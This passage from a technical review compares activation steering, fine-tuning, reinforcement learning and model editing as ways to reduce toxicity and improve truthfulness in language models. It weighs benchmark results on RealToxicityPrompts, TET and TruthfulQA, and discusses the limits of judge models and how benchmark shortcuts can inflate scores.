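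| UDDIA | Optimisation during generation | 0.24 | 0.04 | 26.83 | 0.51 |
| Goodtriever | Retrieval during generation | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.11 | 0.58 |
| DExperts | Reweights next-token probabilities | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 | 0.56 |
| MiMiC, mean only | Activation intervention | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 0.58 |
| MiMiC, mean and covariance | Activation intervention | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.70 | 0.54 |
| ITI | Activation intervention | 0.31 | 0.12 | 33.12 | 0.57 |
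| RADIANT | Activation intervention | 0.27 | 0.09 | 27.10 | 0.58 |

DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining) is the only ordinary fine-tuning method in the table. RADIANT matched it on both toxicity measures and raised perplexity by 2.4 points, compared with 5.6 for DAPT. RADIANT's diversity is the same as the original model's, so its low perplexity probably does not come from repetition. RADIANT also had the lowest expected maximum toxicity of the activation interventions. MiMiC with covariance matching had the same toxicity probability, but its text was less fluent and less varied. The table gives no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance.

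DExperts reduced toxicity most. Besides the original model, it uses one model trained on non-toxic text and another trained on toxic text. For each new token, the program adjusts the original model's probabilities by the ratio of the other two:

p(token) ∝ p_original(token) · (p_clean(token) / p_toxic(token))^α

In the bus example, the original model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.30. Suppose the clean model gives it 0.04 and the toxic model 0.52, and every other token is twice as likely under the clean model as under the toxic one. With α = 1, the weight of "idiot" falls to 0.30 × 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.023, and the combined weight of all other tokens rises to 0.70 × 2 = 1.4. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives "idiot" a probability of about 0.016.

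DExperts probably leads for two reasons. DAPT learns only from clean text, whereas DExperts also uses a model of the text to avoid. DExperts also corrects the probabilities just before the language model picks a word, so no later layer can weaken the correction.

The stronger method requires running three models. If they are all the same size, each token takes about three times as much computation, and the weights take three times as much memory. RADIANT increases the time per answer on GPT-2 Large by 3.01%, or 1.65% in its parallel version. A developer who lacks the computing power or memory for two extra models might therefore accept RADIANT's weaker effect.

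Single outputs are toxic much less often than the toxicity probabilities, because each probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. If the continuations were independent, the original model's 0.25 would mean that about 1.1% of its outputs are toxic. RADIANT's 0.09 would mean about 0.4%, and DExperts' 0.02 would mean about 0.08%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because toxic outputs tend to cluster on certain prompts.

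### AcT on newer models

Rodríguez and colleagues tested AcT on two models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and checked the continuations for toxicity twice, once with a RoBERTa-based classifier and once by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of continuations rated toxic in each check.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, classifier | Gemma-2-2B, Llama judge | Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, classifier | Llama-3-8B, Llama judge | Llama-3-8B, MMLU |
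|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.17% | 13.42% | 53.1 | 5.80% | 15.00% | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 13.43% | 53.0 | 5.57% | 15.73% | 65.5 |
| AURA | 2.12% | 9.04% | 53.0 | 1.90% | 8.12% | 65.5 |
| ITI | 0.74% | 5.36% | 52.6 | 1.60% | 6.53% | 64.7 |
| Difference in means | 0.54% | 4.10% | 51.6 | 1.38% | 5.60% | 64.7 |
| AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 51.3 | 1.35% | 6.68% | 64.5 |

AURA weakens individual activations according to how well they distinguish toxic from non-toxic text. It hardly changed MMLU scores but reduced toxicity less than ITI or AcT did. ActAdd, which uses a single pair of prompts, had almost no effect.

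AcT also rescales activations, but this brought no clear benefit here. Adding the difference in means, fitted one layer at a time like AcT, worked about as well on both models. Both methods were more practical than ITI because they worked best at their natural strength of 1. ITI needed a strength of 8 on Gemma and 3 on Llama, which a developer would have to find by searching.

The measured reduction in toxicity depends heavily on the judge. On Gemma, AcT made toxic continuations 7.5 times rarer when scored by the classifier, but only 3.2 times rarer when scored by the Llama judge. On Llama-3-8B, the corresponding factors were 4.3 and 2.2. The methods rank in roughly the same order under both judges, so the ranking is more reliable than any single reduction factor. AcT also raised the perplexity of Gemma's own continuations, measured with Mistral-7B, from 6.68 to 7.99, which means the text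 became somewhat less predictable.

### LinEAS against reinforcement learning

A later method, LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), uses the same kind of map as AcT but trains the maps for all layers together. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared it with a fine-tuned model and with other steering methods.

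For each number in a layer's activations, LinEAS sorts the unwanted and wanted values, pairs them in order, as AcT does, and averages the squared differences. If the unwanted values are 0, 1 and 2 and the wanted ones are 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is (9 + 6.25 + 4) / 3, or about 6.4. A map that turns the first list into the second lowers it to 0. LinEAS adds up these averages over all layers and reduces the total by gradient descent. It therefore penalizes changes in early layers that worsen the fit in later ones, which AcT cannot do because it fits one layer at a time.

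Every method had the same 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments. The fine-tuning baseline was a LoRA adapter trained by reinforcement learning, using a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier to reward the model for writing non-toxic text. The same classifier scored all the methods in the test, which gave this baseline an advantage, as the paper acknowledges. The baseline also learned from the classifier's scores on text it generated during training, so it received much more feedback than the original comments could provide.

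The test used 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 2,546 from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), which is much harder. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic outputs on *RealToxicityPrompts*, then the percentage on TET.

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.00 / 13.39 | 4.30 / 18.62 | 3.92 / 25.16 |
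| Prompt | 4.07 / 21.02 | 4.60 / 12.32 | 4.20 / 15.69 | 6.80 / 21.22 |
| ITI | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.97 / 20.68 |
| AcT | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.25 / 16.04 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.88 / 15.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.07 / 7.94 | 0.83 / 3.47 | 1.97 / 5.07 | 1.30 / 6.59 |

LinEAS worked best on Gemma, where it made toxic outputs on *RealToxicityPrompts* 5.5 times rarer. On those prompts it did about as well as reinforcement learning in the two smaller models and somewhat worse in the larger ones. On TET, reinforcement learning left less toxicity than LinEAS in all four models, and less than half as much in the two with 7 billion parameters. The paper's abstract describes LinEAS as "on par with far more involved finetuning approaches", but only some of these results support that. It is unclear how much of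 reinforcement learning's lead on TET would remain if toxicity were measured with a classifier not used in training.

Reinforcement learning lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general abilities, by at most 0.6 points, compared with at most 1 point for LinEAS. Its main drawback was its training time of 5,940 seconds, compared with 564 for LinEAS, 16 for AcT and 4 for ITI.

The prompt "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" reduced toxicity a little on TET but increased it on *RealToxicityPrompts* in three of the four models. Judging by their names, the models probably had no instruction training, so they may have treated the prompt as more text to continue. A chat model might respond better, so this result is weak evidence about prompting in current assistants.

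With a penalty for each activation it changes, LinEAS steered only about 1% of the activations in Qwen-7B. Toxicity stayed at a similar level, while MMLU and perplexity improved. Training for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 harmed general performance, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

### Why CAA and ReFT seemed to fail

The LinEAS experiments also included CAA and ReFT, but the paper treats their toxicity results as invalid because the models' general abilities deteriorated too much. Applying CAA in all layers lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 53.03 to 26.86, close to random guessing, and raised DeepSeek-7B's perplexity above 1,000. DeepSeek's toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* fell to 0.07%, but text that close to random is rarely toxic anyway. ReFT lowered DeepSeek's MMLU score from 48.31 to 35.56. It did less damage to Qwen-7B, whose MMLU score fell from 74.26 to 70.43,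 but it also reduced toxicity less, from 25.16% to 20.38% on TET.

CAA's results reflect the settings used more than the method itself. The experimenters searched for a good strength for ITI but kept CAA at 1. When they applied CAA only to the middle layer, it left general abilities mostly intact but barely reduced toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later tried many strengths, and CAA then reduced Gemma-2-2B's toxicity on TET from 18.53% to 4.51% and lowered its MMLU score by 1.3 points. LinEAS reduced Gemma's toxicity to 6.50% in the same comparison, but they applied it to the attention outputs, and its best results in the original paper came from normalisation layers.

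### Steering with a gate

The same experiments tested whether DSAS, the gate described earlier, improves existing steering methods. The training data were 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences and another 32 non-toxic sentences as a control. For each method, the table uses the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3% of its original value. It shows the percentage of toxic outputs on TET, first without the gate and then with it.

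| Method | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 → 8.64 | 4.51 → 3.48 | 14.19 → 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 → 11.79 | 6.97 → 3.17 | 18.76 → 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 → 3.98 | 6.50 → 2.26 | 15.57 → 12.80 |

The gate helped in all nine cases. It leaves most harmless text unchanged, so the developer can steer toxic text more strongly before general performance falls below the limit. Training the gate together with LinEAS reduced toxicity on Gemma to 0.91%, with an MMLU score of 51.62 instead of 53.08.

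The best method depended on the model. Gated LinEAS did best on Qwen-2.5-1.5B and gated CAA on Qwen-2.5-7B. CAST, an older gated method, reduced toxicity to 11.13% on Qwen-2.5-7B, lower than gated LinEAS, but only to 14.07% on Gemma.

Gated steering may narrow the gap with reinforcement learning. In the LinEAS experiments, reinforcement learning reduced toxicity on TET by 66% in the smallest Qwen model, 74% in Gemma and 74% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. In the main DSAS comparison, the best gated methods reduced it by 84%, 95% and 67% respectively. But that comparison contains no fine-tuned model, and it uses the TET toxicity results to select the intervention strengths, which makes the gated methods look better than they would on new prompts. The starting points also differ, since Gemma without any intervention scored 18.53% in one paper and 13.39% in the other on the same prompts. Only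 an experiment that tests gated steering and reinforcement learning together could settle which is better. Pau Rodríguez and Xavier Suau co-wrote the papers on AcT, LinEAS and DSAS, so other groups also need to confirm the results.

### Fine-tuning that penalises toxic continuations

Reinforcement learning is not the only way to use a classifier in fine-tuning. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, a different group from the one behind ROME, add a penalty to the usual training loss. A small auxiliary model estimates R, the probability that the finished text will be acceptable if the model picks a certain token next. The program uses R to compute corrected probabilities q:

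q(token) ∝ p(token) · R(token)

In the bus example, suppose R is 0.1 for "idiot" and 0.9 for every other token. The correction lowers the probability of "idiot" from 0.30 to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.045. Training then minimises

L + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The penalty pulls the model's own probabilities towards the corrected ones. As the model changes, the program estimates R again and repeats the correction. On general text from Wikipedia, an adaptive version of the method instead penalises drift from the original model, much like the penalties against forgetting described earlier.

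Meng and colleagues tested it on Llama-7B and Falcon-7B, both from 2023. They trained on equal parts of Wikipedia text and ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech. The toxicity figures give the percentage of outputs that ToxiGen's own classifier flags.

| Method | Llama-7B, toxic | Llama-7B, MMLU | Llama-7B, common sense | Falcon-7B, toxic | Falcon-7B, MMLU | Falcon-7B, common sense |
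|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0% | 27.2 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered text | 21.9% | 34.6 | 75.1 | 13.6% | 26.4 | 74.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8% | 25.4 | 74.4 |
| Correction during generation only | 16.8% | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3% | 23.6 | 72.5 |
| Penalty | 13.6% | 30.4 | 71.9 | 7.1% | 24.1 | 71.8 |
| Penalty, adaptive version | 14.2% | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3% | 26.1 | 74.5 |

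The adaptive version offered the best trade-off. On both models, it removed slightly more toxicity than reinforcement learning and preserved slightly more of their general abilities. Falcon's MMLU scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its common-sense scores are more informative.

Applying the correction only during generation worked best in the GPT-2 table, but not in this experiment. One reason may be that repeated training improves the program's estimate of R as the model moves closer to acceptable output. In a separate test with 50,000 training prompts, the penalty reduced Llama-7B's toxicity rate on ToxiGen from 23.0% to 10.9%, compared with 12.3% for reinforcement learning and 14.4% for correction during generation.

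Training on filtered text had almost no effect, although DAPT, a similar method, worked well on GPT-2 Large. Meng and colleagues point out that a model trained only on clean text is not trained to respond to toxic prompts. This matters less in the GPT-2 test, which used only non-toxic prompts. The two experiments also used different models and training texts, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who expects hostile users should not rely on filtering.

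Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more toxic, depending on which tokens the loss includes. In another experiment, Llama-7B learned to classify comments as toxic or harmless. When the loss included the comments, the model also learned to write them, and its average Perspective score rose from 0.315 to 0.344. When the loss included only the label, the score barely changed, at 0.314. With the penalty, the score fell to 0.288 even though the loss included the comments. The model also became better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones (0.959, up from 0.910, where 1 is perfect), so it had not simply lost its knowledge of toxic language.

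### Model editing without a common test

None of these comparisons includes a model-editing method. The closest candidate is the kind of edit in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, which removes a toxic direction from a weight matrix by projection. If u is the toxic direction, with length 1, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

Suppose u = (1, 0) and W returns (3, 4) for some input. The edited matrix returns (0, 4), which has no component along u. The edit removes this component for harmless inputs too, which is a problem if u also represents something useful, such as informal language.

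The effect of wrong labels helps explain the comparison with DPO in the paper's title. One way to find u is to compute the difference d between the activations for the toxic and non-toxic text in each pair, add up the matrices ddᵀ, and take the top eigenvector. Swapping a pair's labels changes d to −d, but (−d)(−d)ᵀ equals ddᵀ, so the mistake doesn't affect u. In DPO, the same mistake trains the model to prefer the toxic text. However, pairs that differ mainly in subject can still turn u towards the subject instead of the toxicity.

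Other editing results don't show how editing compares with steering and fine-tuning. DINM was tested on compliance with harmful requests, and Ilharco and colleagues tested subtracting a toxicity task vector on GPT-2 models with different prompts. A direct comparison would require running a projection edit on Gemma-2-2B or Qwen-7B with the TET prompts and the same limits on perplexity and MMLU.

### Bias

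Of the tests in these experiments, ToxiGen comes closest to measuring bias, because it covers hate speech, which targets particular groups. The penalty method reduced hateful text in Llama-7B by more than a third in the mixed-data experiment and by about half in the other. But a model that no longer produces hateful sentences can still treat nurses as women by default. A toxicity classifier would not flag "The nurse said she was tired", even if the model rarely wrote "he".

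Tests such as BBQ and StereoSet measure these assumptions, but the toxicity studies discussed here don't include them in their main results. Siu and colleagues' steering experiments, described earlier, were less encouraging than the toxicity results. Steering improved bias scores only slightly and could make one model agree more often with toxic statements. A method's success in reducing toxicity is therefore weak evidence that it will also reduce bias.

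A useful comparison would apply all three families of methods to one model and report accuracy on each half of BBQ separately. Suppose an intervention makes the model answer "cannot tell" more often. The model's accuracy might rise from 50% to 80% on scenes without enough information and fall from 90% to 65% on scenes that contain the answer. The average would rise from 70% to 72.5%, even though the model now uses the evidence in a scene less often.

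The comparison would also need separate scores for gender, age, religion and the other categories. If stereotyped answers fell by 6 points for gender and rose by 4 points for age, the average of the two would still improve by 1 point. A developer of a hiring tool would want to know about the increase for age, especially if the intervention was fitted only to examples about gender, with no data on older applicants.

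### How far to trust the toxicity scores

Meng and colleagues warn that a poor classifier may rely on superficial cues and that a model fine-tuned with it can learn to do the same. Their method counts a text as toxic if its Perspective score is above 0.1, a much stricter limit than the 0.5 used in the GPT-2 test. A stricter limit catches more veiled insults, but it also catches more harmless sentences to which the classifier gives slightly raised scores, including some that mention minority groups or use African American English.

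A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose none of a model's texts are toxic, but 5% mention gay people, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of these and 1% of the rest. It will flag 1.95% of all texts. If the model stops mentioning gay people, the rate falls to 1%, so measured toxicity almost halves only because the model no longer writes about that group.

Steering can have this effect even when training involves no classifier. If six of the 32 toxic comments mention gay people and none of the non-toxic ones do, the difference between the two sets partly represents that subject. Subtracting it makes the model avoid the subject as well as the insults. Developers can reduce the risk by including friendly sentences about the same groups of people in the non-toxic set, and by counting how often the model mentions each group before and after the intervention.

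The choice of models also limits this evidence. RADIANT's toxicity results come only from GPT-2 Large, and even the July 2026 version of the DSAS paper uses models released in 2024. The largest model in any of these toxicity tests has 8 billion parameters. Most of the prompts are pieces of text for the model to continue, whereas people mostly use current models as assistants that have already had safety training. If an assistant already produces little toxic text, an intervention has less to remove, so its side effects would matter more.

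Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 will also make RADIANT's table hard to extend, because nobody will be able to score new methods the same way. The AcT, LinEAS and DSAS experiments used an open RoBERTa-based classifier, which researchers can store and run themselves. It may make as many mistakes as Perspective, but a stored copy will keep scoring text the same way, so researchers can compare new methods with the old results.

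## Which method makes answers more truthful?

The methods that score highest on TruthfulQA train on pairs of true and false answers by gradient descent through the model, whether they change its weights or its activations. Steering activations without such training helps less, and on some models it does little better than a prompt with worked examples. Model editing is missing from these comparisons, partly because it suits a different kind of error.

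### Knowing an answer and giving it

A model can answer falsely because it has not learned something. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. A model can also answer falsely because it has learned to repeat false claims that are common in its training text. For example, people often write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and the largest GPT-3 model said so too. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods and designed TruthfulQA to provoke them. In their 2021 tests, larger models were generally less truthful. This no longer holds, and *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reports that the most capable models now often score highest.

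Steering might correct an imitative falsehood if the model's activations also represent that the claim is false. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for such a representation in LLaMA-7B. Their best probe, on a single attention head, distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. They reported a gap of about 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers. This gap overstates how much accurate information the model holds, because a probe only has to judge a finished answer and would be right about half the time by guessing.

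Better evidence comes from questions that the developer did not use to build the intervention. ITI, the steering method from the same paper, raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info score on such questions from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a shift in a random direction raised it only to 31.2%. The training questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have either used something it had already learned or acquired a general tendency, such as contradicting the question more often.

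Steering cannot supply a missing fact. If a museum moves to another city after a model's training ends, steering might make the model express uncertainty about where the museum is, but it cannot add the new location. ROME can write the new city into the weights, and fine-tuning can teach it if the examples mention it. But editing the museum's location would not correct the mirror superstition. Editing therefore suits single errors that the developer has already found, while fine-tuning and steering suit a general tendency to repeat misconceptions.

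A developer can also state the missing fact in the prompt, and an intervention can help the model use it. *LoFiT* (2024) tested this with questions that asked the model to imagine a changed fact and reason from it. Llama 2-7B answered 18.9% of them correctly without intervention, 34.5% with ITI and 73.4% with LoFiT, which learns its shifts by gradient descent.

### How researchers train and test on the same benchmark

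TruthfulQA has 817 questions. Lin and colleagues got 437 of them by writing a larger set and dropping those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this filter. They intended the benchmark for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that putting examples from it in the prompt would make a model seem more truthful than it would be in real use.

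Steering studies train on it anyway. Nguyen and colleagues split the questions into two halves, as does *LoFiT*. They train on 326 questions from one half, use the remaining 82 to choose settings, and test on the roughly 407 in the other half. Then they swap the halves and repeat, so no intervention is tested on questions it was trained on.

Editing facts one by one is unlikely to help much with this split, because correcting the mirror superstition and 325 other errors in the first half should not change the answers in the second half. Editing in the test answers would defeat the purpose of the test. A better measure of editing is how often it corrects a known error. In the realistic test by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, ROME corrected 58.5% of the answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat had got wrong.

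### Steering, prompting and LoFiT on Llama-7B

Nguyen and colleagues report the scores in the first two columns below. The third column gives the lowest share of answers that could be both true and informative. Evasive answers such as "No comment" count as true, so in the worst case every uninformative answer is also a true one, and the share is

True − (100% − Informative)

where dividing True\*Info by True gives the informative share.

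| Method | True | True\*Info | True and informative, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.16% | 21.15% | 17.6% |
| ITI | 28.03% | 26.52% | 22.6% |
| NL-ITI | 38.04% | 29.06% | 14.4% |
| FLORAIN | 34.72% | 31.46% | 25.3% |
| Prompt with 50 examples | 39.78% | 36.13% | 30.6% |
| LITO | 41.22% | 39.08% | 36.0% |
| RADIANT | 44.48% | 40.36% | 35.2% |
| Prompt and RADIANT | 57.43% | 49.31% | 43.3% |
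| LoFiT | 69.03% | 59.48% | 55.2% |

RADIANT raised True\*Info by 19 points, and the 50-example prompt raised it by 15 without changing the model. Combining the two worked much better than either alone. LoFiT beat everything else by 10 points, and it also led in the worst case.

LITO generates several answers at increasing steering strengths and selects one. Its score is close to RADIANT's, and the difference could be chance, because a share of 40% measured on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The third column is useful for judging NL-ITI, a version of ITI with nonlinear probes. NL-ITI made many more answers true, but only about 76% of them were informative, so it may have produced fewer answers that were both true and informative than the original model did.

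This comparison may understate ITI's gain. In Li and colleagues' two-fold test, ITI gained 11.8 points on LLaMA-7B, compared with 5.4 in Nguyen and colleagues' test. It also changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence of 0.27 instead of 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues say they used the original settings, but their figures look more like those of a weaker variant in Li and colleagues' paper. That variant shifts activations along the probe's weights instead of the difference in means, and it gained 4.3 points with a KL divergence of 0.06. RADIANT gained more than the stronger version of ITI, though different judge models scored the two.

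### Trained interventions and LoRA

LoFiT's lead might suggest that intervening on activations works better than changing weights. *LoFiT* compared the method with LoRA, which changes weights, and with RED, which learns to rescale and shift activations. It trained all three with DPO on pairs of true and false answers and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The table gives their True\*Info scores.

| Method | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
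|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| ITI | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| LoRA | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| LoFiT | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| RED | 60.8% | 63.4% |

The three trained methods score within about 4 points of each other on each model, and all score at least 14 points above ITI. Training on preferences seems to matter more than whether the trained parameters change weights or activations. The methods differ more in how many parameters they train. On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT trained about 12,000 in its final step and LoRA trained about 4.2 million.

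On the 13-billion-parameter model, ITI raised the share of true answers from 38.6% to 46.9%, but the share of informative answers fell from 93.9% to 78.5%. As a result, True\*Info barely changed.

### The direct comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, the only model on which Nguyen and colleagues had enough computing power to run supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

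| Method | True | True\*Info | MC1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.91% | 19.20% | 23.57% | 0.00 |
| Prompt with 50 examples | 27.30% | 21.82% | 25.34% | 0.00 |
| ITI | 31.09% | 26.94% | 24.68% | 0.13 |
| RADIANT | 38.73% | 30.18% | 25.14% | 0.12 |
| SFT | 38.28% | 35.16% | 35.70% | 0.46 |
| Prompt and RADIANT | 40.41% | 35.36% | 26.18% | 0.16 |

RADIANT and SFT produced true answers about equally often, but about 92% of SFT's answers were informative, compared with 78% of RADIANT's. At least 30% of SFT's answers were both true and informative, compared with at least 17% of RADIANT's. Adding the prompt to RADIANT closed the gap in True\*Info but not in MC1, the multiple-choice score, where SFT was ahead by more than 9 points. SFT trains the model to reproduce TruthfulQA's reference answers, so it may also make similarly worded answers to new questions more probable.

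SFT moved the model's predictions almost four times as far from the original as RADIANT did. Li and colleagues, however, found that SFT shifted LLaMA-7B less than ITI did, with a KL divergence of 0.01 compared with 0.40. They alternated between training on the questions and on ordinary web text, and measured KL on text from the same web collection. Without the web text, KL rose drastically. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention mixing in other text. How far SFT shifts a model's predictions therefore depends at least partly on how the developer fine-tunes it.

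The two studies' results also differ on which method makes answers more truthful. In Li and colleagues' comparison, True\*Info was 36.1% for SFT, 43.5% for ITI and 49.5% for the 50-example prompt. They gave SFT and ITI only 5% of the questions (about 41) to learn from, to make the comparison with the prompt fairer. SFT may need more data than steering to do well, which would fit both results, but the models and training procedures also differed. Neither study compares RADIANT with well-tuned SFT on a model of 7 billion parameters or more.

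### Smaller gains on newer models

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of Llama-7B that other groups trained to follow instructions. RADIANT improved both about as much as it improved Llama-7B, but its gains were much smaller on several newer models.

| Model | Original, True\*Info | ITI | RADIANT | Gain with RADIANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 21.15% | 26.52% | 40.36% | 19.2 |
| Alpaca | 30.39% | 37.67% | 44.51% | 14.1 |
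| Vicuna | 38.24% | 49.27% | 54.87% | 16.6 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 51.87% | 57.02% | 63.68% | 11.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.88% | 35.92% | 37.78% | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 67.20% | 62.30% | 68.17% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50.55% | 50.30% | 53.05% | 2.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues' tables for Mistral and Qwen2 give True\*Info scores higher than the True scores, such as 81.94% against 68.17% for Mistral with RADIANT. True\*Info is a product of two shares and cannot be larger than either, so the columns are probably swapped. The last two rows of the table above therefore use the figures printed under True as the True\*Info scores. With the printed labels, RADIANT's gain on Qwen2 would be 13.4 points instead of 2.5.

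If the columns are swapped, RADIANT raised the share of Qwen2's answers that were true from 64.1% to 77.5%, but lowered the share that were informative from about 79% to 68%. The drop in informative answers therefore offset most of the apparent gain in truthfulness.

Instruction training may already correct many of the errors that steering could correct. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reports that chat models score substantially higher than base models of similar general ability, which suggests that training after pretraining makes models more truthful. This cannot fully explain RADIANT's small gains, because its gain was also small on Llama-3-8B, which originally scored only 32.88%. LoFiT reached 68.80% with a model of that size, so much more improvement was possible than RADIANT achieved.

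Results for the same method also vary between papers. Li and colleagues report that ITI doubled Alpaca's score, from 32.5% to 65.1%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that it rose only from 30.39% to 37.67%. Alpaca's original scores are similar in both papers, so a stricter judge is unlikely to explain the difference. Li and colleagues' intervention changed the model's predictions much more (a KL divergence of 0.61, compared with 0.14), which again suggests that Nguyen and colleagues applied a weaker version.

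### Other questions and longer texts

Nguyen and colleagues fitted ITI and RADIANT to Llama-7B on TruthfulQA, then tested them on NQOpen, about 3,600 real search queries with answers, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Gains on these two datasets would suggest that the interventions had learned more than how to answer TruthfulQA.

| Method | NQOpen, True\*Info | TriviaQA, True\*Info |
|---|---|---|
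| Original model | 17.16% | 87.82% |
| ITI | 16.97% | 91.14% |
| RADIANT | 20.66% | 92.35% |

RADIANT's 3.5-point gain on NQOpen is too large to be chance on that many questions. It is much smaller than the 19-point gain on TruthfulQA, so most of the effect may be specific to questions about misconceptions or to the benchmark's style. It is unclear why the same model scores five times as high on TriviaQA as on NQOpen when both test general knowledge, so the scores are more reliable for comparing methods on one dataset than for comparing the datasets.

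ITI's effect on other benchmarks varies between models. Li and colleagues found that it improved LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice scores on Natural Questions (the source of NQOpen), TriviaQA and MMLU. *LoFiT* reports that ITI lowered all three scores by 2 to 4 points on Llama 2-7B-Chat. On the same model, LoRA lowered the Natural Questions and TriviaQA scores by 1 to 3 points, while the LoFiT method left all three unchanged or slightly higher. Training a model on questions about misconceptions can therefore make it worse at ordinary factual questions, so developers should test for this on their own model.

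Long factual texts are a harder test, because one answer contains many claims. Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 write descriptions, often longer than 1,000 tokens. A language model split each text into single facts, and GPT-4 checked them. Precision is the share of these facts that were true, and recall is the number of true facts relative to a target of 128.

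| Method | Qwen2, precision | Qwen2, recall | Mistral, precision | Mistral, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.54% | 55.42% | 88.18% | 59.23% |
| ITI | 88.01% | 56.73% | 87.82% | 58.73% |
| RADIANT | 88.52% | 56.17% | 89.03% | 59.22% |

RADIANT improved precision by about 1 point on both models. This gain could be due to chance, since there were only 120 texts and no margins of error were reported. Nguyen and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall, and RADIANT's lead is clearer on that score. But most of their F1 scores are higher than the harmonic mean of the precision and recall in the same row (69.02% instead of 67.9% for the original Qwen2), so precision and recall are easier to trust.

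These interventions were fitted to short answers about misconceptions, so their small effect on long descriptions is not surprising. They did not obviously make the descriptions less accurate. On a creative writing test, RADIANT lowered Qwen2's rating from 592.5 to 578.6, and ITI lowered it to 554.6. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a narrower choice of words.

### Judges and shortcuts

The original LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% in Li and colleagues' evaluation and 21.15% in Nguyen and colleagues'. This 9-point difference is larger than ITI's whole gain in the later paper. The main known difference between the two evaluations is the judge model. Li and colleagues checked their judge against people who did not know which model had written each answer. It slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but it did not seem to favour either the steered or the original model,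 so their comparison of the two should hold.

The reference answers are also open to dispute. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false reference answer for each of 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes.

A more serious problem for trained methods is the difference in wording between TruthfulQA's true and false answers, mentioned earlier. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers in the two-option version open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The six surface features alone pick out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy.

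The same work shows that training on the benchmark can teach this shortcut. The researchers had a language model generate 131 new questions in which the false answer has the wording typical of a true one, had a second model check them, and then verified them by hand. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on TruthfulQA as a classifier, was right only 26.7% of the time on these questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. After training on a cleaned set of 476 questions, it was right 45.0% of the time. Steering and fine-tuning could teach a model the same shortcut, for example by making it open more answers with "No", which would raise its TruthfulQA score without making it better informed.

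RADIANT's gain on NQOpen is some evidence against this explanation, because search queries mostly ask for a name, a date or another detail that "No" would not answer. SFT and LoRA with DPO train directly on the wording of the reference answers, so they may be more prone to the problem than steering. A developer could check this by running each method on the 131 questions with reversed wording, and by training only on the cleaned set. The rankings of 14 open models on the cleaned set and the full benchmark were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.915), so researchers would lose little by switching to the cleaned set.

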